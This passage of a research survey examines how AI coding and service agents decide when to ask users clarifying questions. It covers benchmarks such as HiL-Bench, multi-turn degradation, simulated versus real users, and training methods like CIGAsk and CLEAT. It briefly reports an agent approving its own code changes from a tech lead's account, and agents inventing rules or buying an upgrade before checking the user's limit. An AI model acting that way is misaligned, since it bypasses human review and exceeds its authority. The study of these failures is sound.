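A dashboard that shows which agents need attention may help. In a test with 16 developers, Long and colleagues' version increased coding tickets completed in a given time by 63%, and the developers reported less context switching. But the study didn't measure the time lost to each question, or how that changes as the number of agents grows.

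The privacy users give up by answering is also unmeasured. An agent booking a flight to a medical appointment could ask what the appointment is for, or only what time the user has to arrive. Both answers might lead to the same booking, but the first reveals something about the user's health. The cost formulas would treat the two questions as equal if they took equally long to answer. Experiments with simulated users can't show the difference either, because a language model has no medical history to keep private.

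## When to ask during a long task

Once an agent has a question worth asking, it still has to choose when to ask it. Before the work starts, the agent hasn't read the files, so it doesn't know most of what it lacks. Later it knows more, but it has built on its assumptions. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on the wrong table for a quarterly report before realizing that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They propose a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

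value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C),

where C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If 12 of the first 20 actions depended on which quarters the user meant, the answer has lost at least 60% of its value. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, which is often false for code.

### Checks before asking

An agent that notices a gap can run four checks before it interrupts the user:

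1. Can the files, the documentation or past messages settle it? If so, look it up.
2. Does it affect the next step? If not, note the question and carry on.
3. Can the agent easily undo that step? If so, make a reasonable choice, record it and carry on.
4. Can other work go on while the user is away? Either way, send the question now, but if there is other work, do it instead of waiting.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again" but doesn't mention that the shop must charge each order only once. The logs show that most timed-out payments had gone through and only the response was lost. An agent that checks the logs will find this and, without needing to ask the user, write a module that looks for an existing charge before trying again.

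Suppose the agent then finds three more gaps that it can't fill from the files. The request doesn't specify what customers should see if the last retry fails, but the agent's next step is to write the retry logic, which doesn't depend on that wording, so the question can wait. The request also doesn't specify how long to wait between attempts. The agent needs this for the next step, but it is one number in a settings file, so the agent picks five seconds and records the choice. Finally, the shop is switching payment providers, and the agent can't tell which one the module should support. The wrong choice would mean rewriting most of the module, so the agent asks, and includes the question about wording in the same message. While it waits for a reply, it writes tests for double charging, which it needs with either provider.

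Nobody seems to have tested these checks together, but there is evidence that the first one could save users a lot of effort. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening requests left out something the task turned out to need. Users added requirements later in those sessions, and the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful ones from the project or from earlier results and errors.

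Agents aren't yet good at working out requirements that the user hasn't stated. Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks in which the project contains evidence for every unstated requirement. The eight strongest models solved 61% to 83% of the tasks when the request listed all the requirements, but only 3% to 28% on the first attempt when it didn't. In 21 of 100 failures they examined, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. In another 25, it made up a rule although the project documented a different one.

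### HiL-Bench

Sometimes only a person knows the answer. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD, in which a model answers a question by writing a database query in SQL. Annotators edited the requests and files to plant three to five obstacles, called blockers, in each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as a question about "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick; 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East"; and 22% are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones.

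Each blocker has one exact answer, which the agent can't guess, find in the files or work out from the answer to another blocker. Trinh and colleagues discarded tasks that models could solve more than 5% of the time without asking. They also required at least one model to solve close to 90% when it had all the answers.

Most of the blockers appear during the work. For example, an agent asked to filter schools by overall rating may discover only on opening the database that seven columns could hold that rating. In a test using the SQL requests, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it had access to the databases and 11% when it didn't. The drop was smallest for contradictions, probably because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself.

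#### Scoring the questions

The agent asks through a tool run by another language model, which compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Recall is the share of blockers the agent asks about, so it falls when the agent misses a gap. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, so it falls when the agent asks a needless question. The benchmark combines them:

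Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each uncover a different blocker. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

This score discourages batching because a question that covers several blockers gets credit for only one. Every task also contains blockers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent refrains from asking questions when a request is clear.

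#### Results by model

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts. The last three columns combine coding and SQL.

| Model | Coding tasks solved | SQL tasks solved | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 27 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 39 | 50 | 36 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 39 | 49 | 40 | 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 9 | 33 | 42 | 23 | 30 |
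| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 35 | 48 | 39 | 43 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 29 | 29 | 62 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 17 | 25 | 53 | 34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 | 9 | 28 | 19 | 23 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 14 | 12 | 41 | 19 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2 | 5 | 18 | 56 | 28 |

Trinh and colleagues also gave four of these models all the answers in advance. Those four models then solved 86% to 91% of the SQL tasks and 67% to 85% of the coding tasks.

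The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only 1.0 to 1.5 questions per task, so it missed most blockers even though more than half its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only 36% of them were relevant. Opus 4.6 asked a similar number of questions in both domains but found 61% of the SQL blockers and 35% of the coding ones. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in coding tasks with common engineering practice, but more easily notice when they lack a database's own definitions.

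The drop in tasks solved makes the models' judgment look worse than it is, because an agent must find every blocker to solve a task. SQL tasks have four blockers on average. An agent that independently found each one 61% of the time would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% of tasks that Opus 4.6 solved.

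Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranked models by the share of tasks they solved, and Opus 4.7 led in June 2026 with about 28%. In October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at about 80%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 67% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. This measure doesn't penalize needless questions, so the newer models may also interrupt people more.

Whether an agent asks questions also depends on its harness. In *HiL-Dynamics* (2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran the benchmark's tasks in commercial coding agents and found that some harnesses strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has finished planning. By default, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Adding instructions about when and how to ask, and an extra tool for asking, raised these rates to 53% and 15%.

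One instruction tested on HiL-Bench was that agents should not rely even on answers implied by the code. It raised Claude Code's success rate by about a fifth. The instruction suits HiL-Bench because the files there never contain the answer. In the tasks of Liu and colleagues, the files always contain the evidence, so the same instruction would produce many needless questions.

### How quickly an answer loses value

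An agent that waits to ask until it finds a gap in the request may find it too late for the answer to help. Gulati and colleagues tested the effect of delay on 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW*. Their agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, the researchers inserted a message from the user that supplied the missing detail, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They set the delay as a share of the steps the agent took with a complete request. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

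| Missing detail | Complete request | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

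On MCP-Atlas, clarifying a missing goal lost value fastest as the task went on. Telling the agent the goal 10% of the way through the task raised success by 38 points over never telling it, but the gain fell to 10 points at 30% and disappeared by 70%. In one task, the agent had to export data for a spreadsheet and chose the wrong file format by default. An early message fixed this immediately, but a message at 90% came after the agent had already finished.

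Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task. That seems like an overestimate, since the gain on MCP-Atlas fell from 13 points when the information came 10% of the way through to 3 points at 30%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action.

Late answers helped much more on SWE-Bench Pro, probably because a coding agent can revise what it wrote. Supplying the goal 90% of the way through still gained 25 of the 37 points that a complete request would have gained. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that clarification after the midpoint does worse than none. But the delay did waste work. The number of early actions that didn't appear in runs with a complete request rose from 0.7 when the goal was supplied at 10% to 10.4 when it was supplied at 90%.

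The exact figures are uncertain, because each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, and some scores are higher than those with a complete request. There were too few cases of missing context to judge. On MCP-Atlas, when a request lacked a constraint, supplying it from the start didn't improve agents' results, so those tasks can't show whether timing matters. On TheAgentCompany, agents solved at most 29% of tasks with complete requests, and timing had no clear effect.

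When agents could choose whether and when to ask, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the MCP-Atlas results apply here, this is far too late for questions about the goal.

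### Questions, plans and stated assumptions

An agent can handle gaps in a request by asking at the start, showing a plan for approval, asking when it needs the answer, or stating its assumptions for review at the end. No experiment seems to have compared all four on the same tasks.

The start of a task is a good time to ask about the goal, because these questions lose value quickly and the agent can often see the need for them from the request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends confirming the goal and scope before starting, but doesn't test this. An agent that asks only at the start can miss most blockers. On HiL-Bench, Opus 4.6 found 11% of them from the request alone.

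Planning lets the agent read the project before it changes anything. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with a planner that can read files but not change them. The planner writes a plan, and the user approves it or asks for revisions. If a test later fails unexpectedly, the agent can plan again. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asks for a plan when a request is vague so that he can review it before the agent "goes off and does a ton of work". Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also refine plans early so that they have less to review and repair later.

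These reports describe what developers do but don't show that it works. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of plan files on results the most pressing open question. When Liu and colleagues had three models write a plan before carrying it out, none solved more tasks, and Kimi K3's success rate fell from 22% to 17%. The models often stopped exploring too early, so their plans left out requirements. However, the plans were not submitted for a user's approval, which could catch a wrong assumption.

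Approval helps only if the user reads the plan and the plan reveals the gap. A plan with the step "retry failed payments" wouldn't alert the shop's owner to the risk of double charging. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also offers the untested hypothesis that developers review approval requests less closely as the requests add up. Sometimes no person reviews the work. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study of a startup where 71 of 263 code changes went through with only an approval that an agent submitted from the tech lead's account.

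The evidence most directly supports asking when the need arises, because HiL-Bench shows that many gaps become visible only then. This approach also depends most on the agent's judgment and on the user being available to answer.

Stating assumptions for review at the end avoids interruptions, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a simulated user reported a visible problem after each failed attempt, such as an order charged twice. Kimi K3 had solved 22% of tasks after one attempt and 59% after four, compared with 75% when it was given a complete request. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 11%, 30% and 64%. The strongest models left 40% of the reported problems unfixed after two more attempts, most often because they repaired the reported case and not the rule behind it. A list of assumptions might let the user correct the rule directly, though this experiment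 didn't test that. The list would come too late if the retry module were already running and charging customers twice.

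## Getting and using the answer

A question improves the result only if the user understands it, knows the answer and gives it, and the agent then applies the answer to everything it affects. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time, the question works only 66% of the time.

Suppose the agent with the shared folder asks, "Should I apply the retention schedule?" A user who has never heard of the schedule can't answer. "May I delete reports more than five years old?" is easier, but the user may still not know whether an active project depends on one of them. Then the agent has to find out from someone else or archive the files instead. *Asking What Matters* trains its question-writing model, CLARITI, partly to ask questions that users can answer. Once the agent has an answer, it may need to correct earlier steps as well as change its next one. If it learns that the user meant replaced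 drafts, it should also restore any files it has already moved because of their date.

### Replies that don't settle the matter

A user may answer only part of the question. If they say "the ones from before the reorganization", the agent knows to go by date but doesn't know the date. It should keep what it has learned and ask only for what is missing, or look up when the reorganization happened.

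A reply can also be mistaken, so it should shift the agent's belief without necessarily settling it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base REVOIR's belief on Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance that a user who meant this would give this reply.

The symbol ∝ means that the agent scales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the agent starts with the same belief as before, asks "Only the replaced drafts?", and the user says yes. Busy users sometimes say yes without reading carefully, so the table gives a made-up probability of a yes under each interpretation.

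| Interpretation | Before | Chance of "yes" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete by date | 50% | 20% | 0.10 | 26% |
| Delete replaced drafts | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 69% |
| Delete reports from closed projects | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 5% |

If deletion is permanent, the agent should ask another question before deleting the drafts, provided the answer would settle the matter. With a right deletion worth 10 and a wrong one −20, deleting the drafts now is worth only about 0.8 on average, while asking first is worth 8, after subtracting 2 for the question. An agent that took the earlier reply as certain would skip the question and delete the drafts. If the files can be restored and a wrong guess is worth 8, deleting the drafts now is worth 9.4 on average, so the agent should go ahead.

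Repeating the same question wouldn't help much, because a user who misread it once may well misread it again. Showing the user the list of files seems better.

If the user is equally likely to say "I don't know" under every interpretation, that answer doesn't change the agent's belief about what the user meant. But if the agent asks for a cutoff date and the user doesn't know, the user probably didn't have one in mind. If the user instead says "I don't care", the agent can make any reasonable choice.

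REVOIR only approximates Bayes' rule, because its weights come from a language model's ratings of five possible intents. In the trivia test, the ratings were on a scale from 0 to 10. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided the model's word probabilities because typos and text length affect them. But if the model gives the right intent a 10 and the other four a 2 each, the right intent gets a probability of only 10/18, or 56%. A model that rarely gives a zero would therefore make REVOIR slow to accept a clear answer.

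### When the details arrive one at a time

A user who supplies every detail correctly over several messages may still get a worse result than one who wrote a complete request. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one math problem, the first piece asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

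A simulated user revealed at most one piece of information per turn. The model could ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer, and its instructions included no warning that details were missing. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal.

Across more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, performance averaged 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

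| Task | Complete instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other programs | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

#### Ability and reliability

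Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to separate a loss of ability from a loss of reliability. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, which is close to its best result, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The gap between a good run and a bad run on the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

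The models could still do most of the tasks, but much less consistently. However, a drop in performance tends to show up in these measures as unreliability before it shows up as lower aptitude. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that used to succeed in all ten runs and now succeeds in five keeps its full aptitude score, although a user would find it much less able.

GPT-4o still had an unreliability of about 30 points with the temperature set to zero to reduce randomness. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused the same problem, so it doesn't require a long conversation.

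#### Why models get lost

Laban and Hayashi found that models attempted full answers too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept relying on those attempts after users gave more information. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. Reasoning models did no better, possibly because their replies were a third longer and contained more assumptions.

Translating a document a few sentences at a time caused no such loss. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole calculation. An agent should therefore be most careful with answers that affect work it has already done.

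Reminding the model of the details helps only partly. Across four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 with instructions split across turns. Restating everything in a final message raised the score to 76.6, while repeating all earlier details at every turn raised it to 65.3. Laban and Hayashi advise users to gather the details into one message and start a new conversation. An agent could do the same by rewriting the request to include the answers and working from that version. CLARINET reports a similar finding from rewriting each conversation as a single search query.

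#### Newer models

Li, Li and colleagues reran the split instructions on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) and found that the problem was smaller but still present. Splitting lowered the average score by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original test, so the rerun was easier and the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Within the rerun, Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. The rerun included no Claude or Gemini models.

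Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the loss. They replaced each reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss, but results varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points for calls to other programs and fell by 13.3 for Python functions, perhaps because earlier code is useful to build on. Among pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Replacing all earlier replies is therefore a poor general remedy.

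Looking up documents doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found a loss both with and without retrieval. It also reports that splitting a question changes which documents a search finds, so an agent that has already searched should probably search again once it has the user's answer.

### What simulated users know and say

Researchers give simulated users different knowledge and rules. The table compares three tests. In the τ-bench benchmark, agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop.

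| Test | What the simulator knows | What it may say |
|---|---|---|
| Split instructions | Every piece of the instruction | At most one piece per turn, whether or not the model asks |
| REVOIR's trivia test | What the user meant, with background text | One sentence based on the background, or "That is irrelevant" |
| τ-bench | The customer's goal and constraints | Anything, in the role of the customer |

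These simulators always have the information. A strict simulator can also help the agent by refusing to answer. In *LHAW* (Pu et al.), for example, the simulator answers only questions about the removed details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. That reply shows the agent that it has asked about the wrong thing, which a real user may not realize.

A simple calculation shows how perfect answers inflate the benefit of asking. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time without asking and 80% with a correct answer, so a perfect simulator shows a gain of 40 points. Now suppose real users give a correct answer 70% of the time, a useless one 20% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, and that a wrong answer cuts success to 10%. Success with questions is then

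0.7 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 65%,

and the gain is 25 points.

A cooperative simulator can also make questions look less useful. If it gives every detail in its first message, the agent has nothing to ask. It can exaggerate the benefit of asking only if it leaves out some details until the agent asks for them.

### REVOIR's checks

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a small group of people at their university read finished trivia conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, or 81%. A simulator that accepted every answer would have matched slightly more often, because the people were satisfied in 74 cases.

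The simulator was reliable mainly when it accepted an answer. People agreed with 64 of its 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six cases, the simulator rejected an answer that looked satisfactory but conflicted with the user's intended meaning. Real users may let such mistakes pass, so REVOIR's tests with corrections probably overstate how often a user would correct a wrong answer. This matters because REVOIR asks fewer questions when it expects corrections.

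The researchers also checked the language model that scored the answers by having people compare 96 pairs of answers. People preferred one answer in 57 pairs, and the model scored that answer higher in 41 of them (72%). Neither check tested whether the simulator replies to clarifying questions as a person would, which matters most for judging the benefit of asking.

Another test used an inattentive simulated user, which said something like "Just go with your best guess" in 20% of its replies. REVOIR's model of the user didn't allow for this. When the agent's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR still scored highest with both Llama models. With corrections allowed, it scored highest with the larger model and within 0.004 of its information-gain version with the smaller one, while asking about half as many questions.

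With the smaller model, the researchers raised the share of dismissive replies to as high as 90%. REVOIR and its information-gain version held up, while the prompted agents got worse. This is encouraging, but asking had improved the smaller model's answers only slightly, so REVOIR had little gain to lose. Confident but wrong replies would also be a harder test, because dismissive ones are easy to recognize.

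### Real users compared with simulated ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive comparison, found that agents do better with most user simulators than with people. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The same agent then did the same tasks with 31 simulators. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

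About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o simulating a user. People also gave less information at once. A person might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", while a simulator would give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong.

More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, and a more realistic prompt, meant to fix one of them, made it less like people overall. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people gave success rates below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

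The true gap may be larger than 14 points. The participants played a role from written instructions, so they too had the answers in front of them, while a real customer may have lost the order number. But τ-bench's automatic scoring is a doubtful measure of success, since participants said 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful. Zhou and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend to coding or web tasks.

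*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones on moderately difficult tasks, but less often on the hardest tasks. Changing the model behind the simulator changed agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

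*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that such direct comparisons are scarce. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### The findings most exposed

Estimates of how much asking improves results depend most on the simulated user. The recovery figures in *LHAW*, the success rates on HiL-Bench and the gains from CLARINET all rely on prompt and accurate replies. So do the gains from open questions in Kobalczyk and colleagues' programming experiments. Results that favor asking many questions are also doubtful, because a simulated user doesn't lose patience.

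Comparing two methods with the same simulator is safer, but only if the methods ask similar questions. If one asks for an exact file path and the other offers two choices, the ranking could reverse with real users.

How users reply has the least effect on findings about whether an agent notices a gap or asks at all, because the agent makes that first decision before any user replies. These findings include the test results in which models labeled questions as ambiguous but rarely asked about them, and the low ask rates that Ji and colleagues reported in maintenance tasks.

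## Training models to ask

Models may ask so few questions partly because of how developers train them. In ordinary preference training, a rater compares two replies to the same message, and the model learns to write more like the one the rater chose. The rater can check and use an answer immediately, but a question leaves the task unfinished, so raters tend to choose the answer, even when it is based on a guess.

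Suppose a request has two equally likely readings. A model that guesses will satisfy half of its users, while a model that asks first and then answers correctly will satisfy nearly all of them. But a rater who sees only each model's first reply never sees the answer that follows the clarifying question. If the rater reads the request the same way as the model that guessed, they may not notice that it was guessing.

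There is little direct evidence for this explanation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* argues that ordinary training favors safe, generic questions, but it doesn't measure how people rate them. In a related experiment in the paper, a language model ranked questions by quality, and a small model trained on those rankings asked questions on behalf of a customer service agent. The agent's success rate fell to 13.2%, from 15.4% with no questions. Judging questions on their own therefore seems a poor way to pick useful ones, although this rater never had to choose between a question and an answer.

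Other kinds of training don't reliably teach models to ask either. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate about 1,300 conversations that demonstrated clarification. The model never asked for clarification when tested on questions about financial tables. After further training that rewarded only correct final answers, it asked on just 8.7% of ambiguous questions.

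### Earlier methods

STaR-GATE, by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), trains a model on its own successful questions. The model questions a simulated user, and the method keeps the conversations that make a response tailored to that user more likely. Li and colleagues point out that STaR-GATE selects conversations by their outcome without scoring each turn. Training on a successful conversation can therefore reinforce any useless questions it contains.

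Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) address raters' failure to look beyond the current reply. They simulate how the conversation would continue after each reply, then label the one that leads to the better outcome as better. In the example with two readings, the clarifying question would now get that label. But the label is binary, so a question that fully resolves the ambiguity can get the same label as one that barely helps.

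Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced action-based contrastive self-training (ACT). It builds pairs of replies that differ in the action taken, such as asking or answering, and trains the model to prefer the right action. It also refreshes the pairs with simulated conversations as the model changes. On PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial tables, the trained model's answers scored 0.681 for word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

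CollabLLM, by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), includes later turns in the reward for each reply. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted CollabLLM and ACT to a small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested them on the vague and clear task instructions in IN3. The untrained model correctly decided whether to ask on 65.7% of instructions, compared with 66.1% for ACT and 67.9% for CollabLLM. Both adapted versions learned from a fixed set of conversations, so the ACT result may understate what ACT can do when it refreshes its training pairs.

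### Rewarding a shift towards the true goal

More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce replies like the high-scoring ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at ICML in 2026, trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model to ask questions for a separate agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, the small model either asks the user a question or stays silent.

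The training data includes a written statement of each user's goal. The reward is

reward = L(goal | conversation, question, reply) − L(goal | conversation),

where L is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the goal. Silence earns zero. Unlike expected information gain, this reward measures how far one actual reply moved the model towards the truth.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers for gray leather ones in size 10, using a gift card. Asking whether the customer still wanted the exchange lowered L from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how they wanted to pay elicited the gift card number and raised L from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, which is equivalent to nearly doubling the probability of each token.

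Across five agents, the trained model raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters asked 2.6 and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the untrained model did about as well as the trained one (39.6% versus 39.7%), so the main benefit of training there was fewer questions.

The small model acts only after a tool call, so its question can come too late. One airline customer wanted a better cabin for "up to $600". The agent bought the upgrade before the small model asked whether that limit applied to the upgrade or the total cost.

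### CIGAsk

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues propose, has separate rewards for asking a useful question and for asking at the right time. The first, counterfactual information gain, is

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply).

A frozen copy of the model supplies both probabilities. The method limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. The second reward depends on whether annotators labeled the request ambiguous:

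| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also earns up to 1 for its final answer. In one case, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", the user repeated the question, and the model gave the wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

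Removing each reward in turn shows what it contributes. The table gives results on PACIFIC for the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Rewards besides the final answer | Answer score | Score when it asked | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Timing only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
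| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The timing reward teaches the model to ask, and information gain makes its questions more useful. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. In 100 typical questions, the full version would ask for clarification on 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about 60% of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. The same method did much better with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774. Most users would probably prefer the Gemma version.

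The exact gains are uncertain because each version had only one training run. When Li and colleagues changed the timing reward from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, the answer score fell to about 0.70, lower than with no timing reward. This suggests either that the method needs careful tuning or that the best run was partly lucky.

### CLEAT

Both of these methods reward information, even if the agent would act the same way without it. Huang and colleagues instead compare what happens when an agent asks with what happens when it carries on:

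value of asking = average outcome after asking − average outcome after carrying on.

During training, CLEAT restarts the conversation from the same point, with the same hidden goal, usually five times. The agent continues without asking in two runs, asks the most promising question in two, and asks a different question in the last. Suppose the runs without a question score 0.4 and 0.6, and those with the most promising question score 0.9 and 0.7. The value of asking that question is the difference between the two averages, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Each run with that question earns credit equal to its score minus 0.5, so the two runs earn 0.4 and 0.2. If the agent would have done equally well without asking, asking earns nothing on average.

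A second, much smaller model learns to predict the value of asking. Its predictions guide which questions CLEAT tries during training and, afterwards, whether the agent asks. The reward comes only from observed outcomes, not from these predictions. The small model has to keep learning because a question becomes more valuable as the agent gets better at using answers, and less valuable as it gets better at working without them. When the researchers stopped updating the small model during training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

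On IN3, CLEAT asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. That is a large improvement on the untrained model's 65.7%, but about 88% of IN3's instructions are vague, so an agent that always asked would score higher. CLEAT's advantage over that agent is that it proceeded without asking on roughly 72% of the clear instructions, a share calculated from the figures above.

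An agent that decides to ask may still not get everything it needs. On AskMind, a set of requests with information removed, CLEAT recovered every missing point in only 34.9% of tasks, compared with 24.2% for the untrained model.

Huang and colleagues also tried choosing the training questions by information gain instead of predicted value. Scores were lower in all six tests, and on airline tasks they fell from 35.0% to 23.3%. This may be because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the work.

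### CLARITI

Running a coding agent to test every possible question would take too much computation. To build CLARITI, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead worked out in advance which questions tend to help and rewarded the model for asking them.

#### Information that matters

They first sorted the information missing from 112 poorly specified software issues into six kinds. Then they had GPT-5 remove different combinations of these kinds from issues in SWE-bench Verified, and ran a coding agent on 700 of the rewritten issues. The agent's success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the complete versions.

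The researchers used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information mattered. A Shapley value is the average change in the predicted result when one piece of information is added to each possible combination of the others. The researchers scaled these values to add up to one and used them as the weights in CLARITI's reward. The table also shows how GPT-5 and the trained model divided their questions among these kinds of information.

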